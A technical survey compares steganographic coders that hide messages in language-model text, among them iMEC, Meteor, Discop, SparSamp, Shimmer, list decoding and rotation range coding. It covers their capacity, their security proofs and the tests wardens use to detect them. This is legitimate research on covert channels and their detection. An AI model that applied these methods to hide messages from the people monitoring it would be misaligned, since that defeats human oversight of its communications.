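*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* attributes the errors to the probabilistic decoding. But the three worst results also had the least entropy, and the texts were limited to 500 tokens, so many may have ended before all the blocks were determined. Since a random guess gets half the bits right, we would expect about 84% accuracy if about a third of the bits were still undecided. If that is the cause, the stopping rule would prevent most of the errors but make the texts longer.

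The sender knows the receiver's beliefs exactly, so the sender can tell in advance whether the receiver will decode the message incorrectly. The sender could add tokens whenever the receiver's best guess would be wrong, but the length of the text would then depend slightly on the hidden message.

The stopping rule also has the same kind of weakness as Meteor's ending. A warden can compute the beliefs without the key, and would notice if every letter ended just as the uncertainty about its last block fell below 0.1 bits. The sender can again avoid this by continuing to a length chosen in advance. Once a block is certain, its table has a single row containing the model's own probabilities, so the extra tokens are ordinary samples.

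### Messages that are not random

The blocks have to be independent, which is true of encrypted bits but not of ordinary writing. Sokota and colleagues removed this restriction with ARIMEC. It assigns probabilities to possible beginnings of the message instead of to separate blocks. The sender first couples tokens with the possible first characters. When the receiver is fairly sure of the first character, the second becomes the most uncertain, and the sender moves on to it. The possibilities always include that the message doesn't begin as assumed, so the procedure can go back and correct itself.

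A long message has an enormous number of possible beginnings. But if a beginning is improbable, there can't be much uncertainty about how it continues, so the program can rule out all its continuations at once. In tests it often needed to examine only one or two beginnings per step, although Sokota and colleagues have not proved that the search is always fast.

In tests that hid encrypted messages in 100 tokens of GPT-2 text, the older block method had lower joint entropy, so it conveyed more information. But ARIMEC made fewer decoding errors, possibly because it focuses on settling the early bytes before it moves on.

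ARIMEC conveyed far more information than the block method when the messages were unencrypted. GPT-2 wrote both the secret messages and the covertext, using different prompts. ARIMEC used the model's probabilities for the secret messages as its prior, while the block method treated every message token as equally likely. However, the block method would also have gained from compressing the messages with GPT-2 before encrypting them, and the comparison did not include this step.

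Leaving out encryption also weakens security, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, because a warden with the same model and prompts could read the message. The stegotext follows the covertext distribution only if the sender's messages have the probabilities that GPT-2 gives them. In return, the sender and receiver do not need to exchange a key.

### Recovering wasted entropy

The same paper introduces another technique, merging, which does help with encrypted messages. In the first table of the two-bit example, the sender's random choice between C and D for message 11 has 0.97 bits of entropy. This choice comes up a quarter of the time, so it accounts for 0.24 bits of the token's average waste of 0.42 bits.

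With merging, the sender first treats C and D as a single outcome. If that outcome comes up, the sender couples the choice between C and D with whichever block is then most uncertain, which can be a different block from the first. The tokens keep their probabilities because the second coupling uses the model's odds of 60% for C and 40% for D. The other 0.18 bits come from the choice between A and B when the message is 10. Merging cannot recover them because A and B lead to different beliefs.

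Sokota and colleagues tested merging by hiding 10 bytes of encrypted message in GPT-2 text. Without merging, dividing the same message into more blocks raised the joint entropy. Merging removed much of this increase. Small blocks take the least computation to couple, so merging makes the faster settings of iMEC more useful.

### Closer approximations

*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (Compton, 2025) shows that the guarantee of 0.53 bits can be improved. For any ε above zero, an algorithm can come within ε bits of the minimum in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Before this, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee even 0.52 bits.

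The algorithm rounds the probabilities to a limited set of values and works from the largest to the smallest. At each step, it tries matching a large probability with others of similar size or splitting it in half. It records the best result for each combination of remaining values, so it never solves the same subproblem twice.

Compton lists steganography among the applications of minimum-entropy coupling, but no one has shown that the new algorithm improves steganography. For two distributions with *n* outcomes each and an error of 0.1 bits, the bound on its running time is *n* raised to a power of about six billion, times an unspecified constant. Closer approximations would also not remove every loss. In the two-bit example, the greedy coupling is already optimal, so the loss that merging recovers would remain.

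## How many bits per token does each scheme carry?

In most coders since 2023, the sender and receiver share the random choices that an iMEC sender keeps private. For each token, both derive the same random numbers from their shared key, and the sender usually adds one of these numbers to the message, wrapping around at 1, before looking up the token. The coders differ in how much of each token's information they use.

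On GPT-2, the schemes carry between 2.3 and 5.9 bits per token. Models trained to answer questions are much more predictable, often with less than 1 bit of entropy per token. On three of these models, the most efficient coder needs between 80 and 190 tokens to hide a 128-bit message.

### Discop

Ding and colleagues published Discop in 2023. To send one bit, the sender picks the token whose interval contains the shared random number *r* if the bit is 0, or *r* + 0.5 if it is 1. If *r* is 0.20, a 0 gives A and a 1 gives B, because 0.70 falls in B's interval. The receiver also knows *r*, so B can only mean 1. Ding and colleagues describe this as choosing between two copies of the distribution, one rotated by half a turn.

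Every interval in the four-token example is shorter than 0.5, so the two lookups always give different tokens and can carry one bit. Two bits would need four lookups 0.25 apart, and A and B are long enough that two of the four always land on the same token. Discop therefore carries exactly 1 bit per token here, or 56% of the available 1.78 bits.

Discop's rate is generally about log₂(1/*p*) bits per token, where *p* is the probability of the most likely token. Ding and colleagues tested it on GPT-2. When they sampled from the whole vocabulary instead of only the most likely tokens that made up 80% of the probability, the entropy rose from 3.84 to 6.03 bits per token. Discop's rate rose only from 1.84 to 2.29, so the share of the entropy it used fell from 48% to 38%.

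Their improved version arranges the tokens in a Huffman tree and makes a series of two-way choices, each with a new random number. In the example, the sender first chooses between A and the rest, then between B and the last two, then between C and D. A choice sends a bit whenever the two lookups land on different sides, which happens with twice the probability of the smaller side. Adding up the three choices gives

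$$2(0.45) + 2(0.25) + 2(0.10) = 1.60 \text{ bits per token}$$

or 90% of the entropy. On GPT-2's whole vocabulary, the tree raised the rate from 2.29 to 5.76 bits. Building a tree for every token roughly doubled the time of ordinary sampling.

### SparSamp and Shimmer

*Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of Shimmer, describes the loss in token-by-token coders such as Meteor as rounding. A token worth 1.74 bits can carry only one whole bit by itself. In the example, rounding every token down this way leaves at most 1.35 bits per token. Discop's tree exceeds that figure because its shared random numbers let B carry two bits at some steps and fewer at others, but it still loses a bit whenever both lookups land on the same side.

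*SparSamp* and Shimmer keep part of the information from each token for use with the next one. *SparSamp* divides the message into blocks of fixed length. With two-bit blocks, the four possible values start 0.25 apart, and the sender shifts them all by *r*. If *r* is 0.10, they become 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, which give tokens A, A, B and C, so the receiver can identify a block of 10 or 11 after one token.

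After an A, two values remain. For the next token, the sender places them 0.5 apart and shifts them by a new random number. Sparse sampling is named for this wider spacing, which always separates the two values in this example. Half of all blocks take one token and half take two, for an average of 1.33 bits per token, or 75% of the entropy.

Longer blocks waste less because the main loss comes at the last token of each block, which may carry more information than the receiver still needs. Yan and Murawaki note that *SparSamp*'s utilization varies with message length and that its published results stop at 1,023 bits. The method is fast because it needs only the number of remaining values and their spacing, not a list of them.

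Like arithmetic coding, Shimmer (Bai et al., 2025) keeps an interval of possible messages. If the message fraction is 0.6875 and *r* is 0.20, their sum is 0.8875, which falls in C's interval of 0.75 to 0.90, so the sender writes C. The receiver subtracts 0.20 from both ends of that interval and learns that the message fraction lies between 0.55 and 0.70. Later tokens narrow that range.

The difficulty arises when *r* itself lies in the chosen token's interval. If *r* is 0.40, the sum wraps around to 0.0875 and the sender writes A. Subtracting 0.40 from A's interval gives two separate ranges, 0.60 to 1 and 0 to 0.05. Keeping both could double the number of ranges each time this happened, so Shimmer's basic version ignores what the token revealed. A token of probability *p* meets this problem with probability *p*, so the usable information is

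$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

This comes to about 1.30 bits in the example, or 73% of the entropy. Bai and colleagues prove a general lower bound of two thirds of the entropy minus 0.2 bits, not counting a further loss at the end of the text. They also tried remembering the excluded range and trimming it off later, but utilization on Llama 3 stayed at 78%.

### List decoding

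The coder in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* keeps a list of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) possible beginnings of the message. The key determines a separate random draw of a token from the model for each beginning. The sender writes the token drawn for the true beginning, and both sides then delete every beginning whose draw gave a different token.

An A leaves about 45% of the candidates, and a D leaves about 10%. When the list falls to half its maximum size or less, both sides replace every candidate with two longer ones, one ending in 0 and one in 1, which doubles the list and takes in another message bit. Starting from a full list, one doubling after an A brings it back to 90% of the maximum, and three doublings after a D bring it to 80%. The leftover fraction of a bit is kept because the list stays slightly shorter than the maximum.

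The text follows the model's distribution because each draw is an independent sample, whichever candidate is the true one. The program can make a million draws per token quickly because it prepares a table from the vocabulary once per step, and each draw then takes a single comparison. On Llama 3, the coder took 0.052 seconds per token, about the same as ordinary sampling.

The sender adds a suffix that the receiver can also compute from the key, so that the receiver can identify the message among the candidates at the end. The study's tests used a 20-bit suffix, with a reported chance of a decoding error below one in a million. However, that calculation covers only one wrong candidate. A 20-bit suffix has about a million possible values and the list may have over half a million candidates, so accidental matches should be common. No errors occurred in the study's 1,000 samples, which is hard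 to explain from the published algorithm. A 40-bit suffix would bring the chance of an error across the whole list below one in a million, but would add 20 bits to each message.

### Rotation range coding

Yan and Murawaki keep arithmetic coding's shrinking interval but shift the message's position inside it before every token. They treat an *n*-bit message as a whole number and start with the interval from 0 to 2ⁿ, so both sides must agree on the message length beforehand. At each step, the key supplies an offset *o* between 0 and 1. If the interval starts at *a* and has width Δ, the position *d* becomes

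$$d' = a + \bigl((d - a + o\,\Delta) \bmod \Delta\bigr)$$

The sender moves the message's position forward by a fraction *o* of the interval's width, wrapping around to the start if it passes the end.

Take the four-bit message 1011, which is 11 in an interval from 0 to 16. An offset of 0.40 moves it by 6.4 units to 17.4, which wraps around to 1.4. The tokens' boundaries are at 7.2, 12 and 14.4, so the sender writes A and keeps A's segment as the new interval. The next offset, 0.75, applies to this smaller interval:

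| Interval | Offset | Shift | New position | Token | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0.40 | 6.4 | 1.4 | A | 0 to 7.2 |
| 0 to 7.2 | 0.75 | 5.4 | 6.8 | D | 6.48 to 7.2 |

The sender stops when the midpoint of the interval is within half a unit of the message's position. Here the midpoint is 6.84 and the position is 6.8, so two tokens are enough. The receiver works out the same midpoint from the tokens and undoes the shifts in reverse order. Subtracting 5.4 gives 1.44, and subtracting 6.4 gives −4.96, which wraps around to 11.04. The receiver rounds this to 11, which is the message.

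Shimmer would have wasted this A, as it did in the example above, where the message fraction (11/16, or 0.6875) and the offset (0.40) were the same. Shimmer's receiver extracts bits along the way, so it needs a single range of possible messages. In rotation range coding, the receiver waits until the end and traces one point back, so A's 1.15 bits count in full. Adding D's 3.32 bits gives 4.47 bits, just enough for the message.

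Because the offsets come from the key, the message needs no separate encryption. However, a warden with the model could notice that every text ends when its probability has fallen to about 1/2ⁿ, much as with Meteor and iMEC, because the width of the interval depends only on the message length and the tokens' probabilities. This weakens Yan and Murawaki's argument that an efficient warden could not compute the chance that the text stops at a given point.

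Yan and Murawaki also state that the receiver can always recover a unique message, but their stopping rule can let two messages produce the same tokens. Suppose the first two offsets are 0.50 and 0.25. The four-bit message 8 moves to 0 and then to 1.8. Message 15 moves to 7 and then to 1.6. Both produce A twice and stop there because the midpoint is 1.62. The receiver decodes 15 in either case.

These collisions can happen because the interval's width is rarely a whole number. Messages start one unit apart, but wrapping around an interval of width 7.2 can leave two of them only 0.2 apart. The risk to any one message comes mainly from the last few tokens, when the interval is only a few units wide. The sender has the key, so they can decode the text before sending it and add a token if the result is wrong. This would reduce capacity only slightly on average, although it makes the text's length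 depend slightly more on the message.

### One test on GPT-2

Yan and Murawaki compared the schemes on GPT-2 with its whole vocabulary and a temperature of 1. They hid random 128-bit messages in texts that continued 1,000 different openings, each consisting of ten words from a web page:

| Scheme | Bits per token | Utilization | Speed (bits per second) | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
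| Arithmetic coding | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 | 22 |
| Meteor | 4.17 | 72.0% | 950 | 31 |
| Meteor, sorted | 4.77 | 82.1% | 25 | 27 |
| iMEC | 4.16 | 71.4% | 27 | 31 |
| Discop | 2.31 | 39.3% | 218 | 55 |
| Discop, sorted | 5.58 | 95.2% | 44 | 23 |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 96.8% | 1,268 | 22 |
| Rotation range coding | 5.93 | 100.0% | 1,555 | 22 |

"Sorted" refers to Meteor's reordering of the tokens and to Discop's Huffman tree. The last column is simply 128 divided by the rate.

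Rotation range coding and arithmetic coding are practically equal in utilization. Rotation range coding's measured capacity was 0.07 bits per token higher, but its texts also had 0.06 bits more entropy. The rotation itself has little effect on capacity. A version without it carried 5.94 bits per token and was about 3% faster. The small remaining gap to *SparSamp* makes no practical difference to the length of text needed to carry a 128-bit message.

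Larger models reduced the rates but hardly changed the utilization. On Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model not trained for conversation, entropy was about 3.5 bits per token. Rotation range coding carried 3.57 bits, *SparSamp* 3.38, iMEC 2.48 and unsorted Meteor 2.42. Rotation range coding's utilization was 101.4%. Yan and Murawaki attribute values above 100% to the limited number of samples. A small excess could also be real, because where a text stops gives the receiver some information beyond the tokens themselves.

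The speeds depend partly on the programs and the model. On Llama-2-7b, *SparSamp* was more than twice as fast as rotation range coding, at 326 bits per second against 146. Rotation range coding slows down as messages get longer because it calculates with more digits. On GPT-2, its speed fell from 1,512 bits per second for 1,024-bit messages to 605 for 8,192-bit messages.

Sorting is slow with a large vocabulary. In Ding and colleagues' tests, sorted Meteor took more than 13 hours to generate 100 texts of 100 tokens from GPT-2's whole vocabulary, while unsorted Meteor took about four minutes. When only the most likely tokens, making up 80% of the probability, were kept, the sorted version took under five minutes. On the whole vocabulary, they measured a utilization of 76% without sorting and 87% with it. These figures are somewhat higher than those in the table, so a difference of a few points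 between studies means little.

### Why iMEC came out ahead in 2023

When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues introduced iMEC for steganography, their tests gave a different ranking. With 20-bit blocks, iMEC was more efficient than arithmetic coding and both versions of Meteor on GPT-2. In the 2026 test, arithmetic coding used nearly all the entropy and iMEC 71%. The conditions differed in several ways:

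| Condition | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Yan and Murawaki |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 80 bits | 128 bits |
| Tokens allowed | 40 most likely, or a 90% cutoff | whole vocabulary |
| iMEC block size | 10, 16 and 20 bits | not stated |
| Tuning | each method tuned for the task | none described |
| End of an iMEC text | under 0.1 bits of uncertainty in every block | not stated |
| Runs that did not end | about 3% for arithmetic coding and Meteor, discarded | none mentioned |

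Schroeder de Witt and colleagues left out runs in which arithmetic coding or Meteor seemed to enter an endless loop. They acknowledge that this may make the two methods look more efficient than they were. Counting those runs would have increased iMEC's lead, so leaving them out cannot explain it.

They do not explain the loops. For arithmetic coding, one possible cause is padding the message with zeros. For example, the bits 1011 followed only by zeros represent exactly 0.6875. Unless a token's boundary falls exactly on that number, every interval around it contains some values whose fourth binary digit is 0 and some whose fourth digit is 1. The receiver could never determine the fourth bit, however many tokens the sender added. Random padding would avoid this.

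Message length and stopping rules probably had small effects. If arithmetic coding leaves two bits unsettled at the end, it loses 2.5% of an 80-bit message or 1.6% of a 128-bit message. The iMEC rule lets the sender stop before every bit is certain, but with eight blocks the total remaining uncertainty is less than 0.8 bits, or 1% of an 80-bit message.

Tuning may have mattered more, though its effect is hard to estimate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried arithmetic coding and Meteor with precisions of 8, 16, 32 and 48 bits and used the best setting for each. Yan and Murawaki used Python's decimal arithmetic to get enough precision, but they do not say whether they tuned iMEC.

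Truncation helps to explain Meteor's results. In Ding and colleagues' tests, restricting the model from its whole vocabulary to the most likely tokens, covering 80% of the probability, lowered Meteor's utilization from 76% to 67% without sorting and from 87% to 77% with sorting. A truncated model has fewer choices, so more tokens have a high probability and carry no bits. This would have put Meteor at a disadvantage in 2023. Arithmetic coding should not have the same problem, because it carries fractions of a bit forward.

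iMEC's efficiency depends largely on how a token's entropy compares with the size of a block, because each token conveys information about only one block. At GPT-2's 5.86 bits per token, a 10-bit block usually needs at least two tokens, so a 128-bit message in 13 blocks would need about 26 or more. If all the entropy were used, 22 tokens would be enough, but iMEC took 31. Small blocks could therefore account for much of the loss in the 2026 test.

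The 2023 results fit this explanation. On a test channel of 40 equally likely symbols, with 5.32 bits of entropy each, arithmetic coding was more efficient than iMEC with 10-bit or 16-bit blocks. On GPT-2 with the 90% cutoff, arithmetic coding was about as efficient as iMEC with 10-bit blocks.

Neither paper isolates the cause, because neither varied one condition while keeping the others fixed. Testing iMEC with 20-bit blocks on GPT-2's whole vocabulary would show how much depends on block size. iMEC could not come out far ahead, however, because arithmetic coding already reached 99.8% with that vocabulary. Any large shortfall of arithmetic coding in 2023 must have come from the program or the test conditions, not a limit of the method.

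### Models that answer questions

The entropy of GPT-2 is a poor guide to newer models. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* reports tests on versions of Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3 with roughly 7 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The models answered users' questions with their whole vocabulary and a temperature of 1. Ordinary sampling had only 0.82 bits of entropy per token on Mistral, 1.56 on Qwen2 and 0.62 on Llama 3. The rates for Qwen2 and Llama 3 were:

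| Scheme | Qwen2: bits per token | Qwen2: tokens for 128 bits | Llama 3: bits per token | Llama 3: tokens for 128 bits | Llama 3: utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.96 | 134 | 0.36 | 352 | 54% |
| Meteor, sorted | 0.96 | 133 | 0.37 | 342 | 54% |
| Discop | 0.74 | 174 | 0.34 | 379 | 48% |
| Discop, sorted | 1.23 | 104 | 0.51 | 249 | 77% |
| Shimmer | 1.15 | 111 | 0.57 | 223 | 72% |
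| SparSamp | 1.36 | 94 | 0.63 | 204 | 93% |
| List decoding | 1.60 | 80 | 0.67 | 190 | 99% |

Utilization here is the number of message bits divided by the information in the tokens the sender wrote, rather than by the model's average entropy. This removes some of the effect of chance in which tokens are chosen. On Mistral, for example, *SparSamp* carried slightly more bits per token than list decoding (0.81 against 0.79), but its utilization was lower (87% against 98%).

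A message that takes 22 tokens on GPT-2 takes about 190 on Llama 3, even with list decoding. The choice of coder also matters more on Llama 3. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the only other has 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. Discop sends a bit only when its two lookups differ, which happens 20% of the time, so it carries 0.20 bits per token. A tree does not help when there are only two tokens. Shimmer can use 0.31 bits, by the formula above. Arithmetic coding, rotation range coding and list decoding can accumulate nearly all of the 0.47 bits.

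Sorting helps Meteor much less when one token dominates, because a token with a probability above 50% carries no bits regardless of how the tokens are ordered. In Yan and Murawaki's test, sorting increased the rate by 14% on GPT-2 but by only 3% on Llama 3.

*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* includes iMEC in a similar test. iMEC carried 0.61 bits per token on Llama 3, 0.73 on Mistral and 1.62 on Qwen, with utilizations between 69% and 75%. Unsorted Meteor reached 56% to 62%. iMEC was therefore ahead of Meteor on these predictable models, whereas the two were level on GPT-2's whole vocabulary. However, iMEC also made decoding errors and ran slowly in the same test, which makes its advantage less useful. A 128-bit message on Llama 3 would take about 211 tokens and 21 minutes with iMEC.

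The paper's own method carried 0.66 bits per token on Llama 3, enough for 128 bits in about 195 tokens. It resembles list decoding with a shorter list, but works without the model's probabilities. Restricted access to the model therefore need not reduce capacity much.

These studies do not test arithmetic coding or rotation range coding on models trained for conversation. If the two methods keep their nearly full utilization on these models, they should need about as many tokens as list decoding. Any small difference between the best coders would be hard to confirm by comparing separate papers. For instance, *SparSamp* had a utilization of 93% on Llama 3 in the list-decoding test and 82% in the adaptive-sampling test, although both tests used question answering.

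Bai and colleagues' tests of Shimmer show how much the bit rate depends on the test setup. Even with Llama 3 limited to its 100 most likely tokens, they measured about 1.7 bits of entropy per token, more than twice the figure in the other two studies. Different prompts are a likely reason. At Shimmer's best rate in that test, 1.35 bits per token, a 128-bit message takes 95 tokens instead of 223.

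Bai and colleagues' claim that Shimmer has the highest bitrate among practical schemes with security proofs holds per second but not per token. Shimmer sent 38 bits per second on Llama 3, compared with 9 for sorted Discop, but sorted Discop carried more per token, at 1.59 bits. A sender with a slow computer might prefer Shimmer, while one who can send only short texts would do better with Discop or one of the newer coders.

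The sender can also gain capacity by choosing what to write. In the adaptive-sampling tests, Llama 3 had nearly twice as much entropy per token when it wrote Chinese social media posts as when it answered questions. At full utilization, the shortest text that could hold a 128-bit message would be about 96 tokens for posts, compared with about 185 for answers. For Qwen's posts, 36 tokens could be enough. All these figures assume that the receiver gets exactly the tokens the sender chose. Repairs for tokenization ambiguity reduce capacity.

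## Do the security guarantees hold on real computers?

The proofs for arithmetic coding, Meteor and iMEC promise different things, and each assumes conditions that a real program meets only approximately:

| Scheme | What the proof promises | Wardens it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | Divergence per token tends to zero as the text grows | All | Random message bits, exact arithmetic |
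| Meteor | Negligible advantage for the warden | Efficient ones | A secure pseudorandom generator |
| iMEC | Zero divergence | All | A truly random key as long as the message, exact arithmetic |

The security guarantee for arithmetic coding is weaker than it sounds. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* calls it asymptotically perfect security, but the proof divides the divergence by the length of the text, the step that Wang and Moulin object to. The total divergence could stay near two bits. At that level, Cachin's bound guarantees only that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least a quarter of the stegotexts.

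### What a short key gives up

iMEC's guarantee needs a fresh key bit for every message bit. Suppose the sender instead stretches a 128-bit key to encrypt a 1,000-bit message. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a given message can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ciphertexts.

In the chosen-hiddentext game, an all-powerful warden could exploit this. The warden chose the message, so it could decode the text under every key and check whether any key returns that message. An innocent text would pass this check with probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁷². But at a trillion keys per second, the search would take about 10¹⁹ years, so an efficient warden could not carry out the attack.

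For a known message, however, the divergence between the ciphertext's distribution and uniform is at least 872 bits (with the ciphertext's distribution first in the formula), so the scheme is far from perfectly secure by this measure. Stretching the key with a pseudorandom generator therefore reduces perfect security to computational security, even if the coupling is exact. The same is true of the sender's private random choices in iMEC, because most programs also take them from a pseudorandom generator.

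### How rounding removes rare tokens

Ziegler and colleagues store the interval's ends as binary fractions with a fixed number of digits. With *n* digits, the coder has at most 2ⁿ slots to divide among the tokens, and each token gets a whole number of them.

Four binary digits give 16 slots. Rounding the boundaries in the four-token example gives A seven slots, B five, and C and D two each. The probabilities become 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the divergence is 0.008 bits per token. Two digits give four slots. A gets two, B and C get one each, and D gets none, so D never appears in the stegotext, although it makes up one in ten tokens of ordinary text on average.

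Real vocabularies need far more slots. A 12-bit coder has 4,096, so at least 46,000 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens get none at each step. Even a coder with more bits can run short because, as Yan and Murawaki point out, the interval repeatedly narrows and expands as the coder works. When the interval is narrow, it contains fewer slots, so the rounding is coarser.

Meteor begins each lookup with the full 32 bits. Rounding the boundaries changes each token's probability by at most 2⁻³². Over GPT-2's vocabulary, this adds up to a total variation distance of at most 0.000006 per token, which could give a warden an advantage of up to 0.003 over 500 tokens. Meteor's reduction does not cover this rounding error, because it compares stegotext with the output of the same 32-bit lookup on truly random input.

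### The missing-tail test

*Breaking the "Provable Security"* (Cao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses these missing tokens to detect arithmetic coding and Meteor. The warden needs the sender's model but not the key. The warden picks a very small probability as a threshold, runs the model over a collection of the sender's texts, and counts the tokens whose probability in context was below the threshold. The warden also uses the model's probabilities to calculate how many such tokens to expect from ordinary sampling. A clear shortage suggests that the sender's coder cannot produce them.

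Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, presents a coder for receivers whose copy of the model gives slightly different probabilities, and runs this test on it and on several alternatives. The samples of STEALTH and of ordinary text contained about 880,000 tokens each. The scores below are in standard deviations. A positive score means too few rare tokens and a negative score means too many:

| Text | Threshold 2⁻¹⁶ | Threshold 2⁻²⁴ | Threshold 2⁻³² |
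|---|---|---|---|
| STEALTH | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, same sampler as STEALTH | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Ordinary sampling, PyTorch | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32 bits | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16 bits | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12 bits | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test easily detects arithmetic coding at 12 bits, and at 16 bits with the lowest threshold. But these texts had too many rare tokens, whereas Cao, Wang and Hu look for too few. This is probably because rounding can also make a rare token more likely. At 12 bits, a token that keeps even one of the 4,096 slots has at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of being chosen, although the model may give it less than one chance in four billion.

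Fleshman calculates that a 32-bit arithmetic coder on the Qwen2.5 model cannot produce tokens with a combined probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per step. Ordinary text would contain about one such token in every 590,000, so a warden would need several million tokens to be confident that they were missing. This flaw hardly matters for someone who sends a few short messages.

The test also flags PyTorch's standard sampler, which many people use to generate ordinary text. The sampler adds up probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic and picks extremely unlikely tokens too rarely. With the 2⁻²⁴ threshold, exact sampling would produce about 74 rare tokens in the whole collection. PyTorch's score corresponds to about 20, and STEALTH's to about 60. If everyone else on the channel uses PyTorch, a warden with enough text could detect an exact coder because its output matches the model's probabilities more closely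 than theirs does.

A security proof can account for rounding errors. Fleshman shows that the probability of rounding changing which token STEALTH chooses is at most 5.2 × 10⁻¹² per token. The security theorem adds this amount to the warden's advantage for every token the warden sees. Over a million messages of 300 tokens, these additions total less than 0.002.

### Why the measured divergences differ so much

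The published figures for divergence per token range from 0.04 bits down to the limits of the computer's arithmetic:

| Study | Scheme | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Arithmetic coding | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | iMEC | no more than 64-bit rounding error |
| Yan and Murawaki | Meteor | 4.2 × 10⁻² |
| Yan and Murawaki | Arithmetic coding | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
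| Yan and Murawaki | Adaptive dynamic grouping | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yan and Murawaki | Range coding without rotation | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

All of these tests used versions of GPT-2. The first figure is the 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats from 2019, converted to bits.

Precision probably explains most of the range. Range coding without rotation works on the same principle as arithmetic coding, but Yan and Murawaki ran it with Python's decimal arithmetic, which can use as many digits as needed. Its divergence was about a hundred billion times smaller than what they measured for arithmetic coding. Yan and Murawaki call distortion in arithmetic coding inevitable. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma*, write that methods based on arithmetic coding achieve optimal capacity but pose security risks. The range-coding result suggests that a more careful implementation can make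 the distortion negligible.

The 2023 comparison also put arithmetic coding at a disadvantage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that the method's divergence was many orders of magnitude above rounding error, but they had tuned its precision for the shortest stegotext rather than the lowest divergence.

Adaptive dynamic grouping has a flaw that extra digits of precision cannot fix. It sorts the tokens into groups of nearly equal probability and uses message bits to choose one. In the four-token example, the most even split into two groups is 0.55 to 0.45, so choosing each group half the time distorts the probabilities.

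Meteor's figure is harder to explain. Dropped tokens could account for it only if their combined probability were about 3% at a typical step, far more than 32-bit rounding could remove. The program may have used a coarser setting. Yan and Murawaki's definition also puts the model's distribution first, so a single dropped token makes the divergence infinite. A finite result means either that no tokens were dropped or that the program left them out of the calculation.

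Yan and Murawaki also report zeros for iMEC, Discop, SparSamp and rotation range coding. They justify these by citing proofs that the schemes preserve the model's probabilities, so the zeros are little evidence about rounding in the actual programs.

The divergence also depends on the model. On Llama-2-7b, it fell to 0.0007 bits for arithmetic coding and 0.012 bits for Meteor. This model's predictions are more concentrated, which probably leaves less probability on the rare tokens that rounding distorts most.

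### One step compared with the whole text

Most of these figures compare the model's probabilities with the coder's at a single step, given the coder's internal state. The warden doesn't always know that state. Security depends on the distribution of whole texts, averaged over the keys and over any messages the warden doesn't know.

Suppose the sender and receiver derive a new secret coin flip for every token. On heads the coder gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.20, and on tails it gives them 0.35 and 0.40. C and D keep their usual probabilities. At each step the coder's distribution diverges from the model's by an average of 0.042 bits. But the warden cannot see the coin flips, and the two distributions average to exactly 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, so the tokens the warden sees have zero divergence from the model's distribution.

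Averaging over a hidden state never increases the divergence, and some schemes rely on this. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) describes a scheme in which each key rules out some tokens completely, but every token keeps its usual probability when averaged over all keys. Plain arithmetic coding does not benefit from this averaging, because its interval depends only on the text so far and a warden with the model can reconstruct it.

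A step-by-step measurement can also miss a leak. If Meteor reused its mask, D would never follow A, and the warden could see that in the text. But a calculation that assumed a uniform random number at every step would give almost no divergence.

### How small differences add up

If the step-by-step figures do describe what the warden sees, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the warden can gain from them:

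$$d(\text{model},\ \text{stegotext}) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\sum_t D_t}$$

Here *Dₜ* is the average divergence at token *t* in bits, and *d* is the total variation distance, which equals the greatest advantage any warden can have. With the figures above, a text of 500 tokens gives these limits:

| Scheme and study | Total divergence (bits) | Limit on the warden's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding, Ziegler and colleagues | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
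| Adaptive dynamic grouping, Yan and Murawaki | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic coding, Yan and Murawaki | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Meteor, Yan and Murawaki | 21 | none |

An advantage can never exceed 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing once its right-hand side passes 1. This happens after about 1,500 tokens at 0.002 bits per token, and after 68 tokens at 0.042 bits per token. This bound grows with the square root of the text's length, so four times as much text doubles it. The lengths of separate messages also add up if the warden knows they come from the same sender.

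The inequality gives only an upper limit, and the best test may fall well below it. Still, 0.002 bits per token is too much for a regular sender to ignore.

### Texts that stop when the message ends

The length of a stegotext can reveal its sender even if every token has the right probability. A language model ends an ordinary answer by generating a special end token, but Meteor, iMEC and rotation range coding stop at a point that a warden with the model can recognise. Fleshman notes that arithmetic coding and Discop also stop when they have sent the last message bit.

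If someone always sends 128-bit messages by arithmetic coding, the tokens in each text carry just over 128 bits of information in total. The total for an ordinary answer depends on the question and varies much more.

Yan and Murawaki's security proof for rotation range coding compares stegotext with ordinary text of the same length, so it does not cover clues from where the text ends. Jiang leaves the end of the text out of the security model but acknowledges that it could be a side channel. Yan and colleagues list abrupt endings among the field's open problems.

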